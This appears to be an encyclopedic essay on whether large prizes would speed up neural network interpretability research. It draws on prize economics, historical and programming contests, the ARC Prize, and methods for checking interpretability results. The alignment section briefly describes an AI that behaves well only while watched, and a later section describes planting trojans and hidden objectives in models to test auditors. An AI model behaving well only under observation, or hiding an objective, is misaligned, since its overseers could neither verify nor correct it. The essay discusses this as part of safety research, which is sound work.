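# Whether prize funding accelerates progress in neural network interpretability

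## Interpretability, and the proposal to pay for it with prizes

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind most image generators and speech recognisers. Engineers can copy, run and retrain these programs, but nobody can explain how they do most of what they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. In March 2023, on episode 368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, he suggested that billionaires fund very large prizes for interpretability, because in that field one can tell whether somebody has made a discovery.

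### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A language model cuts its input text into short pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit (a "neuron") multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant offset, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, the layer computes h′ = max(0, Wh + b), where h is the incoming list, W the table of weights and b the list of offsets. Nearly all language models are transformers, which also contain attention heads that carry information from one place in the text to another. The model finally outputs a score for every piece of text that might come next.

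Once training is over, the weights stay the same for every input. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, has about eight billion of them. The numbers that pass between the layers, h and h′ above, change with every input, and researchers call them activations.

A person could in principle choose weights by hand. For example, a neuron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, could have weights of 1 and 1 and an offset of −1. Its output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and", and whoever set the numbers knows why each is there. Real networks are trained instead. Training starts from random weights, measures how badly the network predicts a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers design only this process, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson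 and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its exact output for a given input without understanding how the network produces it. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares illustrate this with an analogy in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Somebody asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, and gets a lecture on quantum fields. The lecture may be true, and the physics does determine what the car will do, but the lecture doesn't explain how the gears let the wheels turn at different speeds.

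They also compare modern language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Both are full of numbers, but Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what each number meant and predicted with some confidence how changing one would affect the program's play, which nobody can do for a modern language model.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in practical terms, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. A bare table of weights does poorly on this test. With only the table, you can predict the network's behaviour only by running the whole calculation for each input, and you can't tell which numbers to change to remove one behaviour and keep the rest.

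Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, notes that lenders already cannot use opaque models for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. He also expects better interpretability to put bounds on the errors a model might make.

### What a result looks like

Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described the aim of interpretability in a conversation for Lawfare as an almost step-by-step physical accounting of how a model does what it does. He distinguished it from explainability, which aims to give an explanation that makes sense to the person asking. A bank can give a customer a plausible reason for a refusal without tracing anything inside the model. Most of the prize debate concerns mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to identify the parts of a trained network and the computation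 they carry out.

One kind of finding is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Often the representation is a direction in the activations, a weighted mixture of them that grows large when the property is present. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a small example from Transluce, an independent research lab. In 2024 people noticed that chatbots, asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, tended to choose 9.11. Transluce had already recorded which sentences and words made each activation position in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct most active, and had a second AI summarise the records in English. The researchers asked the model the question, got the wrong answer, and looked up which positions had been strongly active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after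 9.9 as a date or a verse.

So far this was only a correlation, since those positions might have been active without affecting the answer. The researchers then suppressed them, and the model answered correctly. Removing or overwriting part of a network to see how its output changes is called ablation, and it provides evidence about causes. Judging how strong that evidence is is harder, and "How an interpretability result can be checked" discusses it. Yudkowsky, who was at the demonstration, started applauding; he had never seen anyone directly debug a language model's reasoning before. He also remarked that the same bug in a five-line Python program would have been trivial to fix.

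Studying a network one component at a time is difficult because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. Attention heads behave the same way, and some representations may be spread over several layers, so the components engineers designed are apparently not the units in which the network computes.

A popular tool for finding better parts is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. It approximates a list of activations x as a sum, x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a fixed direction and each fᵢ is the strength of that direction on this input. There are typically many more directions than numbers in x. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …). The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes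 using many directions at once, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Researchers hope that each direction found this way will stand for one thing, so that a person can label it, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

The other kind of finding is a circuit, a subset of a network's parts claimed to carry out a particular task. The best-known small example performs modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, for instance, 9 + 5 is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer trained to do such sums and found that it used a Fourier strategy, one built from sines and cosines. Sharkey and colleagues cite this as an instance of machine problem-solving that people understood only in retrospect.

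It works roughly as follows. The early weights turn each number a into an angle, and store the sine and cosine of that angle. On the twelve-hour dial every hour is worth 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The middle of the network multiplies these sines and cosines together in the combinations that schoolbook trigonometry prescribes, for instance

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

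which gives the cosine of the combined angle without ever adding the two numbers. Here the combined angle is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60. The last weights compare that angle with the angle C of every possible answer by computing cos(A + B − C), which is largest when the two angles coincide, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. A neighbouring hour would score nearly as well, so the network runs the same calculation for several different angle sizes at once and adds up the scores. Only the right answer does well on all of them.

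This result is among the most complete in interpretability. Each group of weights has a function that can be written as an equation, and the equations predict the network's output on sums nobody has tried. But the network was tiny and did nothing else. In a language model, a circuit for one task shares its parts with thousands of other tasks, and there is no known equation to look for.

### Alignment, and why it needs a view of the inside

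Yudkowsky is interested in interpretability because of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. He and Soares frame it as a problem about extremely capable systems, and a solution has to work even when the AI can come up with strategies its makers never considered.

Training checks a system's outputs. A system that shares its makers' aims may give the same outputs as one that behaves well only while someone is watching, in which case no amount of training data can distinguish them. Yudkowsky made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He wrote that there was no general way to give a system particular inner properties or to verify that it had them. Interpretability is the obvious candidate for verifying them.

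### Three ways to pay for research

Funders can promise money for a result, reward a result that already exists, or pay for the work in advance. Windham calls the first an inducement prize in *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests*, written for the US National Academies. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea, and in 1919 a New York businessman offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, which Charles Lindbergh won eight years later. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, honours past work and sets no goal beforehand. A targeted grant pays in advance for research on a subject the funder has chosen.

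Economists distinguish prizes from grants by what the money buys. In the terms Williams uses in *Innovation inducement prizes*, inducement prizes are a "pull" mechanism because they reward results, while grants are a "push" mechanism because they subsidise inputs. In practice, they differ in who bears the loss when the work produces nothing. The funder bears it under a grant, but under a prize it falls on the researcher, who has paid for the equipment and spent years on the work.

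Inducement prizes also differ in how they choose a winner. Some go to the first entrant who meets a fixed goal, and others go to the best entry by a deadline, regardless of its quality. The Loebner Prize for conversational computers did both. It promised $100,000 for a machine indistinguishable from a human and gave $2,000 every year to the program that came closest. By the time of Windham's survey, the annual prize had gone out regularly, but nobody had won the large one. A payout in a best-entry contest is therefore weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem.

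The longitude prize, one of the most famous inducement prizes in history, relied partly on grants. The prize attracted John Harrison, the clockmaker who solved the longitude problem, but he lived for years on research grants from the board that administered it. The board never awarded him the prize itself. Windham says historians attribute this to the astronomers who came to dominate the board and preferred a rival, astronomical method.

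It is also hard to say what any prize achieved, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Williams calls this the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes, and the evidence she found was thin. The research organisation Rethink Priorities, which reviewed the subject for the funder Open Philanthropy, likewise found so little published on large inducement prizes that it included evidence on other kinds of prize.

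### Yudkowsky's proposal

The idea of spending heavily on interpretability predates the podcast. Yudkowsky and Soares recall telling a major philanthropic foundation, roughly a decade before their book, that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could work out how. They thought proven researchers from outside could move into the field if paid enough, and that a grantmaker could judge the results much more easily than those of Yudkowsky and Soares's own line of work. A note on the If Anyone Builds It page adds that interpretability suits people with conventional credentials, so a foundation could fund it without having to solve the problem of "giving money to weirdos". The foundation did not spend the billion, but the two say they would still recommend it.

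Yudkowsky was far more sceptical that money would help AI safety as a whole. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that a billion dollars would yield mostly noise, because the field could not recognise real progress. He also did not think that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each would produce great alignment work. They had proved themselves in fields with quick feedback and might do worse without it, and neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He had a little more hope for a credible promise to pay large sums to anyone who had done good work, so long as funders kept this separate from advances to people who might do good work later. Such a promise would be a hybrid of the usual kinds of prize, because funders would announce it beforehand, as they do with an inducement prize, but would not name a goal.

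The podcast proposal is more consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier views than it looks. He suggested offering a billion dollars in prizes to draw young physicists into interpretability who would otherwise go to hedge funds. He had already regretted how such talent was used in *AGI Ruin*, where he imagined a better-run world in which half the people entering string theory had gone into alignment instead. He hadn't simply recommended that someone pay them to do so because he saw no way to judge their work, and he thought interpretability was the one area without that problem.

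He said the money would help only if the funders spent it in exactly the right way. They would not need to wait for access to the newest systems, because older models with public weights already had plenty of unsolved problems that prizes could target. He also warned that newcomers who rush into the field tend to make no progress.

That last warning is in tension with the plan to invite newcomers into the field. The two are compatible if the prize problems are clear enough that entrants quickly learn when they have gone wrong, as physicists do from a failed experiment. Well-credentialed outsiders would then be working in the kind of field where they succeeded before. If the problems are not that clear, the objection from *AGI Ruin* still applies in full.

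### What has to be true for it to work

The proposal depends on four claims: money moves able people, somebody can check their results, more effort yields understanding, and understanding yields safety.

Prizes may not attract the people Yudkowsky has in mind, because a prize pays only its winners, whereas a hedge fund pays a salary. Suppose a physicist gives up a year for a one-in-fifty chance at $10 million. That chance is worth $200,000 on average, which sounds competitive, but the physicist will most likely earn nothing. A funder could instead offer the same physicist a grant or a job. Whether a billion dollars would help interpretability is therefore a separate question from whether a billion dollars in prizes would, and the advice to the foundation addressed only the first.

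The claim about checking matters most, because it is the whole reason for choosing interpretability over other safety research. It has some support. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had resolved the opacity of AI models. Researchers in the field rejected this at once, and a partner at the firm later admitted that it was untrue. But that claim was easy to judge, and the firm had still found well-known technologists to sign a statement containing it. A prize jury would face claims that are much harder to judge.

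Yudkowsky's own attempt to draw such a line shows how hard it is. In *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency*, a question he posted on the forecasting site Manifold, he asked whether anyone would find a useful pattern inside a language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He ruled out a paper in which researchers located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France inside a model called GPT-J and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome, because programmers had stored such facts by hand long before. He also ruled out a map of spatial coordinates and a standard statistical method that the model had rediscovered. A qualifying discovery would have to help explain how language models do things older programs could not, such as talk like a person. Traders at one point put the chance of such a discovery at 26%. Even with several paragraphs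 of exclusions, the final decision rests on Yudkowsky's personal judgment. An experimenter can check whether an edit changes where the model places the Eiffel Tower, but it is harder to judge whether a finding is deep enough to deserve a large prize, and Harrison had a similar problem with the astronomers.

The main argument that more effort would yield understanding is that interpretability is neglected. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 it had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much funding. They also guess that the field was between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needed to be, a range so wide that a billion dollars could cover most of what is needed or hardly any of it. Each generation of models is also more complicated than the one before. Offering prizes for interpreting older models would give researchers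 a fixed target, but what they learn might not carry over to the models that matter.

Yudkowsky never offered interpretability as a solution to the problem of AI safety. He and Soares expect it to help alignment research enormously, but being able to read what goes on inside an AI does not by itself let anyone make it the way they want.

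## How prizes and grants change what researchers work on

Suppose a funder offers a prize of V dollars for solving an interpretability problem, and each attempt costs c dollars, including computing time and the income the entrant could have earned elsewhere. If there are n equally able entrants and one of them is sure to win, each expects to gain V/n − c. People keep entering while the expected gain is positive, so entry stops near n = V/c. A $1 million prize for a problem that costs $100,000 to attempt supports about ten entrants. An eleventh would spend $100,000 to win about $91,000 on average.

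Together, the ten entrants spend $1 million, the same as the prize, and the two amounts are equal for any values of V and c. In this simple model, a prize buys as much work as a grant of the same size. If a year of one researcher's time costs $300,000, Yudkowsky's billion dollars would buy about 3,300 person-years, or 330 people for a decade, whether it funded a prize or grants. A billion dollars would also be huge for a prize, as Williams cites a 2009 estimate that put the whole prize sector at $1–2 billion.

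### What the simple model leaves out

Suppose a prize is worth $1 million, entering costs $100,000, and each entrant has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem. Those who succeed are equally likely to be first and win. With eight entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%, and each expects to win $104,000. A ninth entrant would reduce that to $96,000, which is less than the cost of entering, so entry stops at eight. The first entrant raises the chance of a solution by 20 percentage points, but the eighth raises it by only about 4, because somebody else would probably have solved the problem anyway. A grantmaker can avoid some of this duplication by funding the eight to work on different problems.

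Most people also dislike risk. Suppose that, in the earlier case where someone is sure to win, each potential entrant has $200,000 in savings and cares equally about every doubling of their wealth. Losing leaves them with $100,000 and winning leaves them with $1.1 million. They would accept a one-in-three chance of winning but not a one-in-four chance, so the prize attracts three entrants instead of ten, and the funder pays $1 million for $300,000 worth of work. Splitting the money into several smaller prizes would help, and so would attracting companies, which can absorb a loss more easily. But someone without $100,000 can't enter at all. Grants solve this problem because the money arrives before the result.

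Newcomers face higher costs than people already in the field, which is a particular difficulty for Yudkowsky's plan. For example, an interpretability researcher might be able to attempt the problem for $100,000, while an equally able physicist, who must first spend a year learning the subject, needs $400,000. If ten interpretability researchers are available, they will all enter, and the physicist's expected winnings will be far too low. Even against only two, the physicist's expected winnings from a $1 million prize would be $333,000, so the physicist would stay out. A prize can therefore go to people who already work in the field without drawing in anyone new. To attract outsiders, it has to be much larger, unless the outsiders are much better than the researchers already there.

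Reputation, by contrast, draws more entrants. If each entrant gains publicity and job offers worth R dollars, entry stops near n = V/(c − R). With R at $50,000, the $1 million prize attracts twenty entrants, who spend $2 million in total. If R is larger than c, people will enter without any cash prize.

### Who enters, and what they want from it

Real contests suggest that R is often large. One of the best-documented is the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for clean cars that exceeded the equivalent of 100 miles per gallon and were suitable for commercial production. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) studied the contest through interviews, surveys and observation of the main events. According to MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012), 111 teams entered 136 vehicles and together spent far more than the purse. Three teams each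 spent more than they could have won. Many entrants said winning wasn't a significant motive, and mentioned publicity, new markets and fun.

In the earlier X Prize for private spaceflight, 26 teams similarly spent more than $100 million competing for $10 million. Advocates of prizes like such figures because each dollar of prize money appears to produce ten dollars of research, though someone other than the sponsor has to pay the other nine. The car teams relied mostly on private money, generally from members, their friends and their families, and some of the spending duplicated other teams' work.

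*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), the source of the spaceflight prize figures, studies a much longer series of contests held at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual show. Engineers tested new farm machinery, sometimes on working farms, and judges awarded money and medals. The Society announced the prizes a year in advance. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements and won 1,986 awards. The cash prizes were modest, averaging about a third of the sale price of one unit of the winning machine. Winners gained more from advertising the Society's approval.

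Brunt and his co-authors sorted the machines into twelve categories and looked at how entries in each changed with the prizes on offer. Doubling the prize money brought 7% more entrants, while each additional medal brought 12% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes brought 23% more entrants, but raising their average value slightly reduced entry. Inventors seem to have wanted an award and cared little about the amount of cash that came with it.

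This is very different from the simple entry model, in which doubling the prize doubles the number of entrants. Increasing a prize from $1 million to $1 billion takes about ten doublings, which at 7% each would only double the number of entrants. That is too far to extrapolate from Victorian farm data, particularly as the Society's average prize was worth about £4,000 in modern money, too little to support anyone through a career change. Still, the data support offering many respected awards rather than a few enormous ones.

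Interpretability researchers could use a prize as a credential, even though they have no product to sell. Employers such as Google and Facebook have encouraged some applicants to get a rating from TopCoder, which runs programming contests, and TopCoder's executives noticed little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes. An award that AI companies took seriously might likewise attract researchers even if the sum were small. It would have to be judged well, because an award that often goes to the wrong person soon stops being a useful credential.

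Good judging is expensive. By 1878 the Agricultural Society was spending about £2,000 a year on trials, and the cost was a major reason it later held fewer. Fiona Murray, who led the X Prize study, told MIT News that governments recognise the cost of administering grants but "think that prizes come for free". The car contest's organisers also had to change the rules midway, adding two races and splitting the competition into two divisions.

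### Whether prizes create work or only move it

A prize can attract more entrants without producing more inventions. In 1876, an envoy from the Agricultural Society saw at an exhibition in Philadelphia that Cyrus McCormick's harvesting machines could already bind cut corn automatically. The following year, the Society offered a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine. Its judges withheld the medal because no machine worked well enough, then gave it to an improved McCormick model in 1878. The contest may have sped up improvements to a machine that had been invented before it began.

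Brunt and colleagues therefore also counted patents. The Society might have offered prizes in areas where invention was already speeding up, which could make a simple comparison misleading. But from 1856 to 1872 it followed a fixed three-year cycle, settled in 1855, so the timing of prizes is unlikely to have followed waves of invention. It tested implements for tillage and drainage one year, machines for cultivating and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops for market and food for cattle in the third. If patents in a category rose in its prize year, the prizes are a plausible cause.

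In those years, an additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in the category, and doubling the prize money with less than 1% more. For patents valuable enough that the owner later paid £50 to renew them, the increase associated with a medal was 18%, though this estimate was sensitive to how cash prizes were accounted for. Over the whole century, neither money nor medals had a detectable effect on patents. The evidence that these prizes produced new inventions therefore comes from only seventeen years, and mostly from medals. Even in those years, inventors may have held back finished work until the right prize year, or patented some inventions only because they were about to show them in public.

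The prizes don't appear to have simply drawn inventors away from other kinds of machinery. Of 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation years, 95 changed category, and the prizes had no measurable effect on the odds of changing. Patents also rose among agricultural inventors who never entered, perhaps because they learned from the prize list which problems mattered.

The farm prizes apparently led people to do more of what they already did. This was good news for the Society, which wanted more invention overall, but it is less encouraging for Yudkowsky's plan, because he wants to move people from one line of work to another. The value of moving people also depends on where they come from. If a prize attracts a physicist who would have joined a hedge fund, AI safety gains a researcher, but if it attracts somebody from another part of alignment, the field as a whole may gain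 nothing.

Recognition prizes provide better evidence of researchers moving between topics. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 scientific prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007 to the topics on which each winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics. They matched each one with five topics in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace over the ten years before the prize on six measures, including papers, citations and new researchers. They then compared how the prizewinning and matched topics grew after the prize.

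The gap between the prizewinning topics and the matched ones opened the year after the prize and kept widening. After ten years, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers, attracting 37% more new researchers, and gaining 47% more star scientists (those among the most cited 5% in their discipline). Nearly half of the new researchers were at the very start of their careers, which fits Yudkowsky's focus on young physicists.

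The paper describes the link between prizes and a topic's growth as a statistical relationship, not as proof that prizes cause growth. Prize committees consist of experts, who may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly even when its past growth looks ordinary. Matching topics on past growth cannot remove that bias. Citations grew only 1.9% more when a prize came with money, so the cash seems to have made little difference. A topic can also gain papers and researchers without anyone understanding it better, which is a danger in a field where newcomers tend to make no progress.

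### Whether a larger crowd helps

A funder might not mind if most newcomers fail, provided that one succeeds. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this idea with data from TopCoder, where contestants had 75 minutes to write programs for three problems and automated tests scored the results. TopCoder divided contestants into virtual rooms of up to 20 competitors, and every room in a division received the same problems. Room sizes varied more or less by accident, usually between 15 and 20, because some people signed up and didn't appear. The study could therefore compare how people did on the same problem against more or fewer rivals, using 9,661 observations across 645 problems.

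The average score was 283 points, and each additional competitor in a room lowered it by about 5. Going from 15 to 20 competitors therefore lowered the average by nearly 9%, presumably because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. But a larger room is also more likely to include someone with an unusually good idea. The loss of effort mattered more on problems with a standard method, while adding competitors improved the best score on problems that combined several areas of knowledge and had no obvious method.

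One such problem was to calculate the chance that a team in a three-on-three basketball game would get into position and score despite its opponents. Of the 338 people who opened it, only 47 submitted a program that passed the tests. One contestant wrote afterwards that almost everyone had solved it differently. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, a follow-up with random assignment by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, found that most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, while the most skilled did better.

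In much of interpretability, as in the basketball problem, nobody knows which approach will work, so these results favour an open contest over a short list of invited entrants. But the participants had already decided to enter a 75-minute event, so the results can't show whether anyone would give up a career for a contest lasting years. TopCoder could also identify the best program automatically. If a jury can't reliably identify the best interpretability result, having more entrants would mainly add to its workload.

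### Paying people to change direction

Grants remove the entrant's risk, but they don't necessarily change what people study. A scientist who has spent ten years on one subject has equipment, students and a reputation tied to it, and would lose part of the value of these by switching. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers measured this reluctance to switch using data on how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for particular topics. Persuading a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic took substantial funding.

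Jin and colleagues found that, for 2,853 prizewinning topics with NIH funding, the level of funding was about the same before and after the prize, so extra NIH money cannot explain why those topics grew. Researchers moved to them for other reasons, perhaps because they saw the prize as a sign of good career prospects. Jin and colleagues warn that other funders may have behaved differently.

If established scientists are expensive to move to a new subject, a funder can look for people who haven't settled on one yet, such as doctoral students. A funder can also support a person instead of a project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for long periods and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles and specified the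 expected results in advance. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more new lines of work. Some of the difference may come from the institute's selection of people it considers promising, although the study tried to adjust for that.

This kind of funding gives someone time to learn a new field, which cost the physicist in the example above $300,000. It also requires the funder to judge people before they have results, which Yudkowsky thought funders could not do for alignment. The comparison between Hughes and NIH doesn't settle whether he was right, because biology already had good ways of recognising promising scientists.

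### The ARC Prize

The closest large case in AI is the ARC Prize, which began in June 2024 with a pool of $1 million. It uses visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A computer checks whether the answer matches exactly, so no jury has to decide whether an idea is important, and a large AI prize should be more likely to work here than in most other areas.

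The organisers of the ARC Prize contest counted 1,430 teams and 17,789 entries in its first year, and knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had shifted their priorities to work on the puzzles (ARC Prize, 2024). These start-ups are the clearest sign that an AI contest can redirect professionals, though the count comes from the organisers themselves. The number of teams is weaker evidence, because submitting a program takes little effort. Cash can't have been much of an incentive for most teams, since the entire pool came to about $700 per team and the first prize for the best score that year was $25,000.

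The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, but MindsAI, the team responsible, was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its code. Inventors faced a similar choice in the eighteenth century, when the Royal Society of Arts initially refused to give prizes for patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of the society's prizes, found that inventors with commercially valuable work typically chose patents over prizes. A contest that requires openness may therefore lose the entrants with the most valuable results. In interpretability, those entrants would be AI companies, if they found a method they wanted to keep secret.

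For 2025 the organisers introduced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, so scores from 2024 aren't comparable with later ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported 1,455 teams and a winning score of 24.03%. On December 4, 2026, the organisers released that year's results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, four teams passed the 85% target, and the organisers awarded nearly $1 million across this contest and a newer one with interactive games.

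The rise from 24% to 91% in about a year is weaker evidence for prizes when compared with the progress of general-purpose AI models over the same period.

| Contest | Puzzles | Teams | Winning score | Systems outside the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% | 53.6%, on a leaderboard without prizes |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24.03% | 54%, Gemini 3 Pro with added software |
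| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466, including the games contest | 91.25% | above 90%, GPT-5.6 |

The scores in each row come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them are not meaningful. In 2024 the organisers kept a second leaderboard that allowed large commercial models and about a thousand times as much computing, but offered no prize money. To their surprise, scores there rose at almost the same pace as scores in the contest. This suggests that prize money wasn't the main cause of the improvement, although the second leaderboard benefited from the same publicity and people on both could use the same ideas.

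Commercial models then moved ahead. In late 2025 the start-up Poetiq built software that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers, raising its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. By Christmas the company had reached 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). GPT-5.6 passed 90% in 2026, before the contest results came out, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

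Contest entrants couldn't use these models because their programs had to run without internet access. They also had a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, whereas Poetiq's 54% had cost $31 per puzzle. But they could download open models, which were also improving, so some of the general progress in AI reached the contest directly. Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 and won the games contest. The team said the gains in an earlier games entry came from better base models and from letting the model work with images, and that hand-built tools had made results worse.

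An AI that could solve these puzzles would have existed by the end of 2026 without the contest. The prize may well have contributed programs that solve them cheaply, offline and with published code. Chollet and his co-authors had already described accuracy as mainly an engineering problem in January 2026, and said that solving the puzzles efficiently needed new ideas. The prize may also have encouraged AI companies to work on this kind of reasoning, since four leading ones reported scores on the puzzles when they released models in 2025. Part of the "general" progress may therefore be due to the prize.

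It would also be hard to tell how much a prize for interpreting a fixed set of older networks had sped up progress. AI agents are getting better at research generally, and might solve many of the prize problems about as soon without the prize.

### Prize problems that somebody solved

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. One was the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a proof online in 2002 and 2003. He had been working towards it since the 1990s, before the prize existed, using a method that Richard Hamilton introduced in 1982. When the institute awarded him the million dollars in 2010, he turned it down. A list of successful prizes could include this one, even though it didn't prompt Perelman to start the work.

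Another was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved it in November 2026. The prize had stayed at $1 million for 26 years while inflation reduced its value, but AI systems had become better at mathematics. The prize may have helped to keep the problem on people's minds, but it was already one of the most famous in mathematics, and a company wanting to show what its AI could do had plenty of reason to try it.

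Nobody can observe when mathematicians would have solved these two problems without the prizes. The better studies of prizes use a comparison instead, such as the same farm machinery in a year without prizes, or the same programming problem in a room with fewer competitors. Most large prizes offer no such comparison, and Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that promotes prizes, acknowledges that they differ too much to be easily compared.

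Williams recommends field experiments, and interpretability would suit one fairly well. A funder could list forty problems of similar difficulty, choose twenty at random, and offer prizes only for those. If researchers solved many more of the twenty with prizes, the prizes would be the likely reason. The funder would still have to check that researchers hadn't abandoned the other twenty, by comparing the total number solved with progress in earlier years. It would also need a reliable way to tell which problems researchers had solved.

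## How an interpretability result can be checked

A prize for explaining neural networks needs a test that wrong explanations fail. Researchers mostly use four kinds of test. They plant something in a network and see whether a method finds it, overwrite parts of a network to see whether the parts in an explanation are the right ones, use an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs, or hide an objective in a model and ask auditors what it is. Each test produces a number that a prize could depend on, but the numbers measure different things, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

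### Finding something planted

The simplest way to know the correct explanation of a network's behaviour is to train that behaviour into it. For example, experimenters might train an image classifier to label any picture with a small yellow square in the corner as a toaster, and to work normally otherwise. Such a hidden behaviour is called a trojan. Researchers who don't know about the square then study the network and say what they think triggers the behaviour, and the experimenters compare this with the real trigger. The section "The interpretability contests held so far" describes several contests that have used planted trojans.

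Experimenters who plant a trojan in a network know only one fact about how it works, but they can know the full workings of a network compiled from a program. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that converts human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, so anyone with the code can check an explanation against it. However, compiled networks differ from trained ones in important ways, and the tool's developers doubt that anyone will ever use it to compile a full language model.

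*InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 transformers that researchers trained to implement the same circuits as compiled programs, so the weights come from training but the experimenters still know the circuit. Another network follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers proposed for GPT-2, an early language model. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary".

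Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), who introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), trained a similar network for the same task and had each method rank its connections by importance. The score is the chance that a connection from inside the planted circuit ranks above one from outside it, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing averages about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings scored 0.44.

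Experimenters can test an interpretability method by planting a known circuit in a network and checking whether the method finds it. A method that passes can find that kind of circuit in that kind of network. It may still do badly in networks where nobody planted a circuit, because experimenters choose circuits they can describe, and ordinary training may not produce anything so tidy. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a known circuit in a tiny network is unlikely to find an unknown one in a large network.

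### Overwriting the claimed parts

An ordinary trained network comes with no known correct explanation to compare a claimed circuit against, but experimenters can still test the circuit by replacing all the activations outside it. The replacements might be average activations over many inputs, or activations from a similar sentence with a different answer. If the circuit is responsible for the network's original answer, the network should still give that answer.

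The usual measure is a faithfulness score. It starts from some number for how well the network does the task, such as the amount by which its score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". The experimenters take this number for the full network, for the network with everything overwritten, and for the network with only the circuit intact. Then

faithfulness = (circuit − ablated) / (full − ablated).

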